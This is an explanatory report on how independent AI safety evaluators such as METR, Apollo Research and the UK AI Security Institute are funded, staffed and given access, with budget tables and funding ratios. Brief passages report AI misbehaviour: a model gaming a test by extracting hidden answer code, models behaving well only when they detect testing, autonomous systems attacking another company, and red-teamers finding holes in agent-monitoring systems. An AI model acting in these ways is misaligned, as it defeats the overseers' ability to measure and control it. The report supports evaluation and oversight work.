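# Funding and staffing independent AI safety evaluation: philanthropy, venture capital and fellowships

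## What independent AI evaluators do and who funds them

Independent AI evaluators are organisations that test advanced AI systems, and the safety practices of the companies that develop them, for the benefit of people outside those companies. These developers make the most capable general-purpose AI models, and the best known are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. An evaluation is a structured test or investigation of what an AI system can do, how it behaves, or how well its developer controls the risks. Governments and the public use the results but mostly do not pay for them, so the money comes from donors, state budgets, investors and sometimes the developers.

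The field is young, and the evaluators' common body, the AI Evaluator Forum, has existed only since December 2025. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) found specialised evaluators only in the United States and the United Kingdom, several of which focus on one area: Apollo Research mostly looks for deception by AI models, SecureBio looks for biological risks, and Transluce studies what goes on inside a model.

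Some evaluations take much more effort than others. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, written before 2025 by the AI Security Institute, the British government's testing body, describes four techniques. The least demanding is a set of questions, with a second AI model grading the answers against experts' marking schemes. An agent evaluation gives the model software tools and a long computer task, such as finding a hidden "flag" in a target system. In red-teaming, experts try to draw dangerous help out of the model or break its safeguards. A human uplift study compares people who have the model with people who have only ordinary tools such as internet search. The institute expected light automated testing to take one to two weeks, including checks and reporting, and the deepest testing to take several weeks.

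### One test, from access to publication

In June 2026, METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) tested Claude Mythos 5, a new Anthropic model. METR is a nonprofit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out computer tasks on their own. It wanted to know, among other things, whether Mythos 5 could do an AI developer's research without people. Some researchers fear that AI capable of building better AI would advance too fast for anyone to oversee.

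Anthropic let METR send tasks to Mythos 5 through an API and shared a little more information about the model's abilities. METR (2026) then ran the model on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks. Mythos 5 generally did better than an early version of its predecessor and solved some tasks that no public model had solved in METR's earlier tests. But it sometimes misread subtle instructions, and on a separate, more open-ended research task it made poor choices about which measures of success to pursue.

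METR had hoped to set an upper bound on Mythos 5's abilities by finding tasks that the model reliably failed. The 38 tasks did not provide one, and METR wrote that it would need to build more hard tasks to get it. It relied instead on the trend across earlier models and on information from Anthropic, and on 9 June it published its judgement that Mythos 5 was likely unable to fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. That judgement rests partly on tests and partly on evidence that Anthropic selected.

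Tests can also fail for reasons unrelated to budget. Later the same month, METR (2026) tried to measure the "time horizon" of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which is the length of task (in skilled-human working time) that the model completes in half of its attempts. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had run on the same test software. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that showed the expected answer. The score depended heavily on how METR detected and counted the cheating, so it is a poor measure of the model's ability.

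The developer also has a say in the text. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the GPT-5.6 Sol post. For Claude Opus 5.5 in September, METR (2026) worked without pay and had ten business days of access for its capability tests. Anthropic could review and edit METR's draft before METR signed off on the final wording. None of this shows that either company changed a conclusion, but it does mean that an evaluator's independence has to be checked separately for each arrangement.

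### Why a developer's own tests are not enough

A developer's staff know the model best and have the most access to it, but their employer makes money when the model ships. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* lists this conflict of interest as one of the main problems with companies assessing themselves. Readers of a developer's safety document cannot tell which tests the company ran but didn't report, or how hard it tried to make the model misbehave.

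The developer also cannot fix this by publishing everything, because some of the relevant information would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive, as Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains. Anthropic's answer is to let outsiders see the material and publish their reasoned conclusions about it.

The most practical argument for independent evaluation is that outsiders find problems. In March 2026, METR reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents and had found several new vulnerabilities. In October, it reported a similar result at OpenAI, where one METR employee and one from the research group Redwood Research had carried out the same kind of exercise. Both companies have large safety teams, and the weaknesses were in their safety systems. The Frontier Model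 Forum, the developers' own industry body, also accepts that third-party assessment can help to "confirm or build confidence in safety claims", though only "in appropriate contexts".

Outsiders can promise only so much in return. Before 2025, the AI Security Institute thought the science was too immature for an evaluation to certify a system as safe. Methods have improved since then, but so have the models, and METR's trouble finding tasks hard enough for Mythos 5 suggests that the models are staying ahead of the methods.

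### Four kinds of evaluator

METR, the standard example of a nonprofit evaluator, lists among its supporters The Audacious Project (a funding initiative housed at TED), the Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences and several pooled funds, which collect money from many donors and allocate it centrally. A small part of its income comes from a contract with the European AI Office. METR takes no money from AI companies and cannot accept donations from employees of the leading ones, but it uses large amounts of free "tokens", the units in which developers meter and sell the use of their models. In August 2026, METR announced that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months.

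Goodfire is a venture-backed company that works on interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings. Its investors expect growth, so it needs paying customers, and the obvious ones are the firms that build models. OpenAI took Goodfire on as an evaluator in November 2026 and described its own researchers as the primary audience for the findings. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thought this looked a lot like contract work. Unlike METR, Goodfire can be bought, and Mowshowitz passed on a press report that OpenAI had considered buying it for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had declined.

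The UK AI Security Institute is a government body that began building its testing team in November 2023. It tests models before and after release and offers its testing software, Inspect, for free. Its particular advantage as a state evaluator is access to national security expertise on weapons and cyberattacks that a charity would struggle to get. The institute is also one of METR's funders, so the categories of evaluator overlap.

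Accenture, the fourth example, is a consultancy. Its specialist AI business, Faculty, leads a partnership that will test Anthropic's models and their safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Accenture and Anthropic each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for such work, an average of at least $200 million a year each. METR's $71 million in six months would come to about $142 million a year if donors kept up that pace. A large consultancy has far more staff than METR, but it also sells services to businesses that deploy AI and sometimes to those that make it.

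### People, computing power and access

All four need skilled people first. Evaluators must know how a test can mislead, for instance when a model behaves well only because it has detected that it is being tested. They must also keep inventing harder tasks as models solve the old ones. METR, one of the best-known teams in the field, lists about 25 technical staff on its website.

Evaluators' second need is computing power, because running a capable model through long tasks many times is expensive. Funding can meet this need fairly directly, but developers often provide the computing power for free. This saves the evaluator money but makes it rely on the company it is testing.

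Unlike funding, access to a model can come only from its developer, so doubling METR's budget would not by itself have extended the ten days it had with Claude Opus 5.5. The most limited access is a few days of sending prompts to a nearly finished model. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR also got a "railfree" version and the model's raw chain of thought, the text it writes to itself while working out an answer. Deeper access covers the company as well as the model. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models so that it could assess the risks from AI agents working inside the companies.

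### Where the money comes from

Three forms of funding matter most here. A grant is money a donor gives for a purpose without asking for repayment or a share of the organisation. A venture investment is a purchase of shares in a young company that the investor hopes will grow very large. A fellowship pays a person for a fixed term to do research under a mentor, often as a way into the field.

*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* (2026) is the best attempt so far to trace this money. It links each of the 519 evaluations cited in 75 public system cards, the safety documents that developers publish with their models, to the organisation that ran it and to that organisation's funders. The developers ran 68% of the evaluations themselves, which leaves roughly 166 run by other organisations, or a little over two per card.

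The same few outside evaluators assess models for one developer after another, and some take money from developers whose models they help to evaluate. Their funding comes from a small set of recurring philanthropic, corporate and government sources. Some overlap would occur by chance in any small field, so the study compared the pattern with what random allocation would produce and found the actual funding significantly more concentrated. This is a practical worry for anyone running an evaluator, because if one large grantmaker (a person or body that decides where donated money goes) changes its priorities, several supposedly separate organisations could lose income in the same year.

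The map covers only what evaluators and funders disclose, so it omits anonymous donors. The true share could be higher than 68%, because developers run internal tests that they never mention, or lower, because outsiders publish work that no system card cites. The figure also counts a quick automated test the same as a month of investigation. Even so, it is the most useful guide available to who is visibly involved.

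Critics have raised a similar concern about personal ties between evaluators. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, examined the twelve member organisations of the AI Evaluator Forum and found the same people involved in several of them. One METR board member, for example, had been a founding advisor at Transluce. He traces much of the field's growth to donors from effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct money and careers to where they do the most good. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reported attacks on some evaluators over the same ties. Overlapping careers do not prove that anyone altered a finding, but they make it hard for a sceptical government to get an independent second opinion.

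### The rush for embedded evaluators in autumn 2026

Outside testers had often been able to test a model only in its final form, shortly before release. That came to look inadequate in the summer of 2026, after OpenAI's autonomous systems attacked the AI company Hugging Face. The problem arose much earlier in development, and Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that no test of the final version could have caught it. It proposes embedded evaluators, whose staff work inside the developer with nearly the same access as employees.

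In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed the company to giving such a team "ongoing, employee-like access", and Sam Altman of OpenAI made a similar pledge on 12 September. Six days later more than 100 people signed the AI Evaluator Forum's letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They asked that no developer own or govern its evaluators or do other significant business with them, that evaluators keep full editorial control, and that payment not depend on their findings.

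The arrangements that followed vary widely. Anthropic was first, announcing on 15 October that it had begun giving METR access. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, reported that the team has six members and that Anthropic cannot veto their findings. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) added that Anthropic supplies their equipment and workspace. A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four evaluators, each with its own scope. Two of them detailed their terms, Apollo Research in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

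| Evaluator | Developer | People and time | Right to publish | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Six staff | Own reports; no veto, but Anthropic may require some redactions | Boero; EconoTimes |
| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Six staff for four months | Two reports; OpenAI may request redactions of confidential material, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | Apollo Research; Mowshowitz |
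| Transluce | OpenAI | Six weeks from early December | One report; OpenAI may request redactions; nothing on internal-only models | Transluce |
| METR | OpenAI | Two planned assessments | Own reports; OpenAI may redact confidential material and ask for delays | OpenAI |
| Goodfire | OpenAI | Interpretability researchers | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some publication | Mowshowitz |

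OpenAI gives its embedded evaluators less access than Anthropic does. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four evaluators seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Anthropic, however, redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

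Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR could not do this job because it had too few staff, too many social ties to the company, and no authority that Anthropic could not revoke. A month later, Anthropic announced terms that give it no veto over METR's reports, which answers part of his complaint. But his point about staff has become stronger, because METR now has six people at Anthropic and two assessments to carry out at OpenAI, and Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire all need people for OpenAI in the same few months.

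## What an evaluation team costs and how to staff it

Pay is the largest cost of an evaluation team, and METR's job adverts are detailed enough to build a budget from. By June 2026, METR (2026) was offering general technical staff $285,548 to $503,116 a year, and was open to paying exceptional researchers much more. Jobs that need rarer skills pay more. METR's *Member of Technical Staff, Cyberforensics* lists $402,048 to $578,583 for people who investigate incidents from inside a developer, and METR's *Platform Engineer, Application Security* lists $328,000 to $579,000 for an engineer to protect METR's own systems. All three ranges are base salaries in Berkeley, California, and exclude benefits.

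Older figures are a poor guide to current salaries. Most US charities must file a public tax return, Form 990, which lists their best-paid staff. ProPublica's *Model Evaluation And Threat Research* summarises METR's return for 2024, when nobody earned more than about $275,000, including benefits and pay from related organisations. The lowest salary METR now advertises for technical staff is higher than that. The return is still useful for estimating how much of a budget goes on salaries, which made up half of the $8.2 million METR spent that year.

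### A budget for one developer and for five

Suppose a team has six evaluators embedded at one developer, the number METR has at Anthropic. Four earn about $395,000, the middle of METR's technical range, and two are investigators who earn about $490,000. One of the six leads the team, and a security engineer and an operations manager support it.

A larger organisation has one such team at each of five developers. It also employs ten researchers who build new tests, five research managers, four security engineers and ten operations and policy staff, for a total of 59 people including the teams. All these staff numbers are assumptions.

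Only some of the smaller costs are based on published figures. For operations staff, METR's *Technical Recruiter* gives a pay range of $150,000 to $200,000 in 2024, and the budget uses the top of that range because pay has risen since. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists a $600,000 grant from July 2026 solely for computing. Epoch AI is a research nonprofit that tracks AI progress and tests models, so its needs are roughly similar to an evaluator's.

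| Yearly cost in $ million | Six evaluators, one developer | Thirty evaluators, five developers | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | 2.56 | 12.80 | Middle of METR's ranges; mix of roles assumed |
| Central researchers | 0 | 3.95 | Ten at $395,000; number assumed |
| Research managers | 0 | 2.50 | Five at $500,000, near the top of METR's technical range; number assumed |
| Security engineers | 0.45 | 1.80 | One or four at $450,000, the middle of METR's range; number assumed |
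| Operations and policy staff | 0.20 | 2.00 | One or ten at $200,000; number assumed |
| Benefits and payroll taxes | 0.64 | 4.61 | Assumed 20% of salaries |
| Computing | 0.60 | 3.00 | Epoch AI's grant, assumed once per developer; free tokens not counted |
| Security tools and outside testing | 0.15 | 0.50 | Assumed |
| Legal work | 0.25 | 1.25 | Assumed $250,000 per developer |
| Office, travel, insurance, recruitment | 0.40 | 2.95 | Assumed $50,000 per member of staff |
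| Reserve | 0.88 | 5.89 | Assumed target of six months' spending, saved over three years |
| **Total** | **6.13** | **41.25** | |
| **Total if pay doubles** | **10.62** | **73.52** | Benefits and reserve rise with pay |

Pay, including benefits and payroll taxes, is about three-quarters of spending before the reserve. Doubling it therefore raises the total by 73% for the small team and 78% for the large organisation. Doubling the legal budget would add less than 5%, so a founder can improve the estimate most by refining the salary and headcount figures.

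The totals may be somewhat low, because salaries are 61% of the small team's spending before the reserve but were half of METR's in 2024. If METR's proportion still held, the small team would cost about $7.5 million and the large organisation about $54 million.

As another check, the AI Security Institute (AISI) has a budget of £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. That is at most £660,000 per technical employee, or about $860,000 at an assumed $1.30 to the pound. The large organisation would spend about $720,000 for each of its 49 technical staff before the reserve. The two figures are reasonably close, since AISI's budget also pays for policy and strategy teams.

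Keeping six people inside a developer all year could cost much more than this. METR expects its investigators to work inside a developer for up to several weeks at a time, probably with one to four colleagues. Between visits they practise, build tools, write up results and help with hiring. If evaluators spent half the year on that work, keeping six inside the developer at all times would take twelve evaluators, and the small team's budget would rise to about $10 million.

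METR's work explains security costs that may look high for an organisation this small. It runs early versions of unreleased models, which write and execute unchecked code, sometimes for days, so an engineer has to build barriers to contain them. METR also holds confidential information about several competing companies and could lose access to all of them after one leak. Its adverts for security jobs list commercial products for monitoring logs, managing identities and protecting laptops, and the tools line in the budget is for products like these. The legal work is mostly negotiating access agreements and then arguing about redactions.

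METR's $71 million in commitments would fund the large organisation in the table for about 20 months at current pay, or nearly a year at double pay. At least one evaluator could therefore afford to cover five developers. Staffing is the larger gap, since METR had 35 staff in August 2026 and the organisation needs 59.

### Free model access as income in kind

The computing line is low because it leaves out the free tokens that evaluators get from developers. These tokens are income in kind, meaning something of value received instead of money. METR uses them for research and engineering as well as for evaluations. EconoTimes reported that Anthropic also gives METR's embedded team desks and equipment, which are income in kind too.

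An evaluator should record such gifts in its budget at list price, as both income and an expense. Otherwise the team looks cheaper than it is, and donors cannot see how much of its work depends on the company it is evaluating.

An evaluation team still has a computing bill when its tokens are free. METR's cloud engineer manages outside suppliers of chips and AI models, and runs many thousands of small isolated computing environments at once. Those environments cost money no matter which model is being tested.

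The estimated cost of replacing the tokens is the number of tasks multiplied by the attempts at each task, the tokens per attempt and the price per token. METR used 38 tasks for Claude Mythos 5. If a team made ten attempts at each of 38 tasks, using 50 million tokens per attempt at $5 per million tokens, each attempt would cost $250 and the whole round $95,000. Ten rounds a year would cost $950,000. If the six evaluators each also used $500 of AI per working day for coding and analysis, that would add $690,000 over 230 days.

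On these assumptions, replacing the free tokens would cost about $1.6 million a year and raise the small team's total from $6.1 million to $8.0 million. The tokens would therefore make up nearly a quarter of the resources the team uses. For the large organisation, the same method gives a replacement cost of about $9.4 million a year before the reserve.

The number of tokens per attempt is the least reliable estimate here. If long tasks needed ten times as many, testing would cost $9.5 million a year, more than the rest of the small team's budget. An evaluator that already gets free tokens can replace this guess with figures from its own usage records in an afternoon, and should do so before telling a donor what independence would cost.

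Paying for tokens would also only partly free an evaluator from the developer, because donors can buy access to public models at list price but not to models that exist only inside the company. AISI is better placed than most evaluators because it has priority access to more than £1.5 billion of computing, which lets it run many experiments without a gift from a developer.

### Developers' advantage is in shares

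Developers compete with evaluators for the same people and offer far higher total pay. Anthropic's staff reportedly cost it $1.7 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or about $107,000 per person per month (Kabir, 2026, *Anthropic’s employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter*; Hale, 2026, *Anthropic employee wages are now costing the AI giant over $100,000*). That is about $1.3 million per person a year.

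Most of that is in shares. *Anthropic 人力成本曝光* (杨, 2026) reports that the company had 5,300 staff and that shares made up $1.1 billion of the quarter's cost. That works out to about $830,000 a year in shares for the average employee, leaving about $450,000 for everything else, including salary, bonus, benefits and payroll taxes. An evaluator in the middle of METR's technical range costs about $470,000 with benefits. METR's *Careers* describes its base salaries as "competitive with top AI labs", and these figures make that believable.

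The comparison is rough, because Anthropic's average covers everyone from sales staff to senior researchers. Someone with an evaluator's skills probably earns more than average there. The share figure is also an accounting cost, and what employees eventually get depends on the share price.

A nonprofit has no shares to give, so it could close the pay gap only with cash. Doubling METR's pay would still leave an evaluator more than $300,000 a year behind Anthropic's average. Matching that average for the six embedded evaluators alone would raise the small team's budget from $6.1 million to about $11.5 million. A large donor could afford that, but Anthropic could raise pay again much more easily than the donor could match the increase. Anthropic's staff costs were only 15% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and METR's $71 million would cover less than four days of those costs.

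### What limits METR's growth

METR has described its main constraint in two ways, and the difference matters to donors. In an older fundraising appeal, METR wrote that growing its team was the central constraint on doing more and better research, and that recruiting was "to some degree, constrained by our fundraising" because AI companies were raising pay so quickly. At that point, a donation could plausibly have paid for another researcher.

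By August 2026 the position had changed. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, told Business Insider that METR could raise the money it needed but was limited by the supply of people. She wanted a team many times larger. *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (金融界, 2026), a Chinese summary of the interview, reports in its title that even $500,000 a year does not attract enough people. Barnes's account is more credible because charities seldom announce that they can raise enough money, since doing so discourages donors.

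METR had already tried higher pay. In December 2025, METR's *(Senior) Research Engineer / Research Scientist* posting listed a pay range of $250,000 to $450,000, and in March 2026 METR offered the same range to researchers who would also manage others. By June, METR had raised the bottom of its technical range by 14% and the top by 12%. Five months is too short to judge whether that worked, but Barnes was still short of people in August.

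The higher pay did coincide with some good hires. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers March to June, attributes these to interest from candidates and support from donors. METR hired researchers from top PhD programmes, an experienced chief operating officer and the founder of another nonprofit, and moved some of its strongest infrastructure contractors into permanent jobs. The report gives no numbers and does not mention hiring any experienced research managers.

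METR, at least, would therefore gain more from another good senior researcher than from another million dollars. A smaller evaluator with no reserve may need the money more. Whether the whole field is short of money is a separate question.

### The hiring bottlenecks, in order

Junior researchers are the easiest research staff to find. METR advertises a job running its tests, *Member of Technical Staff, Evaluation Execution*, at $286,000 to $503,000. It requires strong software engineering, speed and attention to detail, but treats an understanding of research as a bonus. A good programmer from an ordinary technology company could qualify, so money can ease a shortage of these staff within one hiring round. Fellowships also supply candidates.

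A new evaluator may not notice that a model misread the task or cheated to reach the right answer. Someone more experienced has to read the transcripts with them for the first few months, so an organisation that hires ten juniors at once will soon run out of people who can do this.

Experienced researchers are much scarcer. An embedded evaluator has to know how developers train their models, follow technical arguments about safety and notice what is missing from a company's evidence. *Independent AI auditors have a recruitment problem* (Irwin, 2026) quotes Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas, as saying that "the AI universe is a very small one", and reports that training people for this work may take longer than many expect.

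Demand for evaluators could rise suddenly. Irwin describes a Massachusetts bill that would require each large developer to undergo a yearly compliance audit and an independent assessment of catastrophic risk about every four months. Five developers would need at least five audits and fifteen risk assessments a year. METR admits that it does not yet run evaluations with the scale, speed and reliability that regulation would need.

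Higher pay can help an evaluator hire an experienced researcher within months. It helps the field as a whole less, because the recruit often leaves a vacancy at another evaluator or safety group. The field gains more when the recruit comes from a developer or a neighbouring profession. Computer security is the best example, since thousands of people investigate break-ins for a living and METR's forensic and security jobs draw on those skills. These recruits still have to learn how AI agents misbehave, but that takes much less time than starting from nothing.

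Research managers take the longest to add, even with enough money. In its March advert, METR wanted people who could judge work on several different problems, give useful feedback and catch mistakes early. Those skills take years of research and then some practice at supervising it. An organisation can promote its own researchers, and METR pays for management coaching, but each promotion takes an experienced researcher away from the tests. The large organisation in the budget needs five managers for 40 researchers, or one for every eight. If it could find only three, it should probably hire only 24 researchers, even if it could afford 40.

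Operations staff come from a far larger labour market, because accountants, recruiters and office managers do not need to know how a model works. A team with funding can usually hire them within a few months. Senior posts need more careful hiring. METR posted its advert *Director of Operations* (2025) in August 2025, and it was still online in April 2026, although adverts often stay up after the post is filled. METR wanted somebody who could add structure and still keep its "scrappy-but-professional" culture.

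Operations and recruiting staff are often the best first use of a new donor's money. If researchers are booking travel, chasing invoices and arranging their own interviews, an operations manager on $200,000 can free up time for several people who each cost twice as much. A good recruiter also helps fill the harder vacancies. METR's hiring process can include a coding test, paid take-home work, interviews and a trial of about two days in the office, and somebody has to keep the process moving while the candidate has other offers.

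### Keeping people

There is little public data on how many evaluators leave for developers, but an evaluator who moved to Anthropic on average terms would gain about $830,000 a year in shares. METR says that keeping up with safety research means hiring people who might otherwise work at a developer, and those people could presumably still get a job at one.

Replacing someone costs money, such as the $21,000 that METR offered in December 2025 to anyone who referred a successful research candidate, but the lost time matters more. If one of Apollo Research's staff left one month into their four-month assessment at OpenAI, and a replacement took three months to find, the assessment would end before the new person started.

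People also move from developers to evaluators. Barnes left OpenAI in 2022 to found METR. AISI's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, used to lead OpenAI's governance team, and its chief scientist and research director have between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. People who have worked at a developer know what its internal documents usually leave out, which could take an outsider years to learn.

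Moving to an evaluator can be expensive for developers' employees. Anthropic wants its evaluators to hold no shares in the company, because owning them would be a conflict of interest. A former employee who joined its embedded team would have to sell their shares first and give up any future share grants. An evaluator that wants to recruit from developers should expect some candidates to be waiting until they can sell.

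To keep its staff, METR offers a good salary and benefits that include matching pension contributions up to 8% of salary, 21 weeks of leave for new parents, unlimited holiday, relocation support and daily meals. Developers can offer all of this too, but METR has an advantage on visas that is harder to copy. As a nonprofit, it can sponsor foreign researchers for the US H-1B work visa outside the yearly cap, so they do not have to enter the lottery.

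A cash bonus for staying is another option. Paying each of the six evaluators $100,000 after two years would average $300,000 a year, about 5% of the small team's budget. This might keep someone who likes the work but has started to worry about buying a house in Berkeley, though it would not keep someone whose main aim is to get rich, given what developers pay.

Secure funding also helps an evaluator recruit. AISI advertises "long-term resourcing commitments", and an evaluator with several years of donations promised can tell recruits that their jobs don't depend on the next grant. METR ended 2024 with net assets worth about eight months of that year's spending. A new evaluator with two months of funding would find it much harder to persuade someone to leave a developer.

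## How to judge whether evaluation is underfunded

In August 2026, METR had donors willing to pay and too few people to hire. That doesn't settle whether evaluation is underfunded, because people use the word for at least three different claims. Some mean that markets will never pay for enough evaluation, some that spending on it is tiny beside spending on AI, and others that good projects never start, or have to stop, because nobody will fund them. Any of these can be true when the other two are false, and only the last directly implies that another donation would help.

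### Would anyone pay for it without donors?

Economists call something a public good if one person's use leaves no less for others and it is hard to exclude people who haven't paid. Published evaluations fit this description well. When METR posted its judgement of Claude Mythos 5, every government, insurer and business customer could read it for free.

Suppose a test costs $1 million and the result is worth $50,000 to each of 50 organisations. The total benefit is $2.5 million, so the test is worth running. But no organisation will pay more than $50,000, and each would rather wait for the others to pay. In theory, society should keep adding tests until the combined benefit of one more only just covers its cost, but buyers who each count only their own benefit will stop long before that point.

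*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) draws its version of this argument from the economics of information security, where a company may spend too little on protecting data because its customers bear much of the loss from a leak. A developer is in a similar position if somebody uses its model to attack a hospital. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) concludes that governments should fund evaluation as they fund measurement standards, through public institutes with legal protection from the companies they test. It adds that the market may pay the best evaluators less than their work is worth to society.

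Developers have a reason to pay for some unfavourable findings. When METR's staff found holes in the systems that monitor agents at Anthropic and OpenAI, both companies learned what to fix. Developers have less reason to pay for findings that will be published, because a bad public result can reduce a developer's sales and attract regulators, while most of the benefit goes to other people. A market will therefore supply private reports more readily than public ones, and will rarely supply comparisons that make the paying customer look worse than a rival.

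Some useful tests have no obvious buyer. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) describes an evaluator who wanted to work with "zero-days", software flaws that the software's maker doesn't yet know about. He said his team would have to buy them for $50,000 to $100,000 each, in a market where the Russian and North Korean governments also bid. One developer dismissed the concern and told him that its model could find new flaws by itself on the open internet. Ten zero-days would cost at most $1 million, so a donor could pay for a test that the developer evidently did not want to buy.

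The case against donors paying is that developers have their own reasons to fund many evaluations. *What's the deal with evals*, a sceptical post about the nonprofit sector, cites the maxim "never ask a philanthropist for something capitalism gives you for free". A developer wants to know how well its model writes code, and will advertise a good score. A charity that builds another coding test is doing the developer's work for it, and may also give it a new target to train against.

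A funder can test the public-good claim by asking, for each proposed evaluation, who would pay for it without the grant and whether that payer would publish a bad result. The coding test fails because someone would pay for it anyway. A public comparison of how much rival models help someone planning a biological attack probably passes, because each developer would want to see its own result but few would pay to publish everyone's.

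Even a strong public-good argument shows only that a market left alone would supply too little evaluation. Donors and governments have already added a lot of money, and the argument doesn't show whether it is enough. It also doesn't address access. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) points out that a few companies control the terms of access, whether or not they invite the evaluator in.

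### The spending ratio

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta plan to spend $720 billion to $740 billion on capital projects in 2026, much of it on data centres for AI. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) puts Amazon's share at $220 billion, Alphabet's at up to $205 billion, Microsoft's at $170 billion and Meta's at up to $145 billion.

The best current list of AI safety donations is the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) from Manifund, a platform where donors fund projects in public. Manifund updated the bulletin on 1 November. The figures below come from the bulletin's summary, and many are Manifund's best guesses.

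| Funder | Donated in 2025, $ million | Expected in 2026, $ million |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 1,000 |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 200 |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 |
| Astralis Foundation | No figure | 100 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 64 |
| Lightcone Commons | 0 | 45 |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | 15 | 40 |
| Five smaller funders | 17 | 53 |
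| **Total** | **566** | **1,852** |

On these figures, donors will give about $1.85 billion to AI safety in 2026, which is 0.25% of the $740 billion that the four companies plan to spend.

The $1.85 billion total is approximate, partly because it counts some money twice, for example when one fund gives through another. The OpenAI Foundation's $250 million is especially uncertain. In June the foundation was finalising a little over $130 million in grants for AI resilience, and by November it had not published a list of them. Using $130 million instead would make little difference, lowering the total to $1.73 billion and the ratio to 0.23%. The larger problem is that grantmakers often commit several years' money at once, so part of the total will pay for work in 2027 and later.

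Safety funding was far smaller in 2023, when the three main safety funds gave about $80 million between them. More than half of that came from Open Philanthropy, which has since renamed itself Coefficient Giving and is still the largest funder. Manifund's newer database, Trace, lists more than 4,500 grants going back to 2003, worth $2.8 billion in all. The donations expected in 2026 equal two-thirds of that total. Trace is good for looking up who paid an organisation and when, but it fills gaps with estimates. For the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, Manifund itemises only 9% of the $47 million it has recorded.

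These totals cover all of AI safety, and most of the money goes to work other than evaluation, such as research on making models behave as intended, training programmes and policy. Nobody seems to publish a total for independent evaluation, but figures for three large organisations give a rough idea. METR has $71 million in commitments, and the AI Security Institute has about $86 million a year. Epoch AI will receive $68 million from Coefficient Giving over three years, or about $23 million a year.

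Together that is $180 million, or $1 for every $4,100 of capital spending. This total is too low because it leaves out Apollo Research, SecureBio, Transluce and other governments' institutes, although the three organisations also do work other than evaluation. Adding the $400 million a year that Accenture and Anthropic together expect to invest would raise it to $580 million. Evaluation funding is small relative to capital spending either way, but how small depends a lot on whether work that a developer helps to pay for counts as independent.

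The choice of comparison matters even more. Capital spending goes toward buildings and chips, many of which serve ordinary cloud customers, and Amazon's figure includes its warehouses. At its third-quarter 2026 rate, Anthropic spends $6.8 billion a year on staff. The same $180 million is 2.6% of that, about a hundred times its share of capital spending.

A small ratio of evaluation funding to AI spending doesn't by itself show a shortage, because the cost of evaluating a model doesn't rise in proportion to the cost of building and running it. A developer that serves the same model from twice as many data centres does not need twice as many evaluators. The five-developer organisation budgeted earlier would cost about $41 million a year, or $1 for every $18,000 of the four companies' capital spending. That would still pay for a team at every developer on the list.

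Changes in the ratio are hard to interpret too. Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and building up the field in 2024, and was on track for more than $1 billion in 2026, according to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). Fitzgerald's figures imply that the four companies spent about $250 billion in 2024. Coefficient Giving's commitments therefore doubled as a share of the companies' capital spending in two years. That doesn't mean any shortage halved, because the models also became more capable and harder to test.

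The ratio of evaluation spending to development spending matters where evaluators and developers compete for the same researchers and computing. More spending on AI pushes up researchers' salaries and can push up the price of computing, so an evaluation budget that was enough in 2024 may buy much less in 2026. The best way to account for this is to price the needed evaluations at current rates and compare the total with the money available.

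### Good projects turned away

A high rejection rate is weak evidence of a funding shortage because funders also reject bad proposals. A project that competent reviewers endorsed but nobody funded is stronger evidence.

Manifund reports figures close to this for grantmaking.ai, a small grant programme that it houses. In a round that closed in July 2026, the programme received 581 applications, its reviewers endorsed 91, and 33 projects shared $1 million. At least 58 endorsed projects therefore got nothing from the round. At the average grant of about $30,000, funding 58 more would have cost roughly $1.8 million. This is a real shortage, but one rich donor could have covered it. Some of these projects may have received money since, because Lightcone Commons, a new platform through which several donors fund projects, imports applications from grantmaking.ai.

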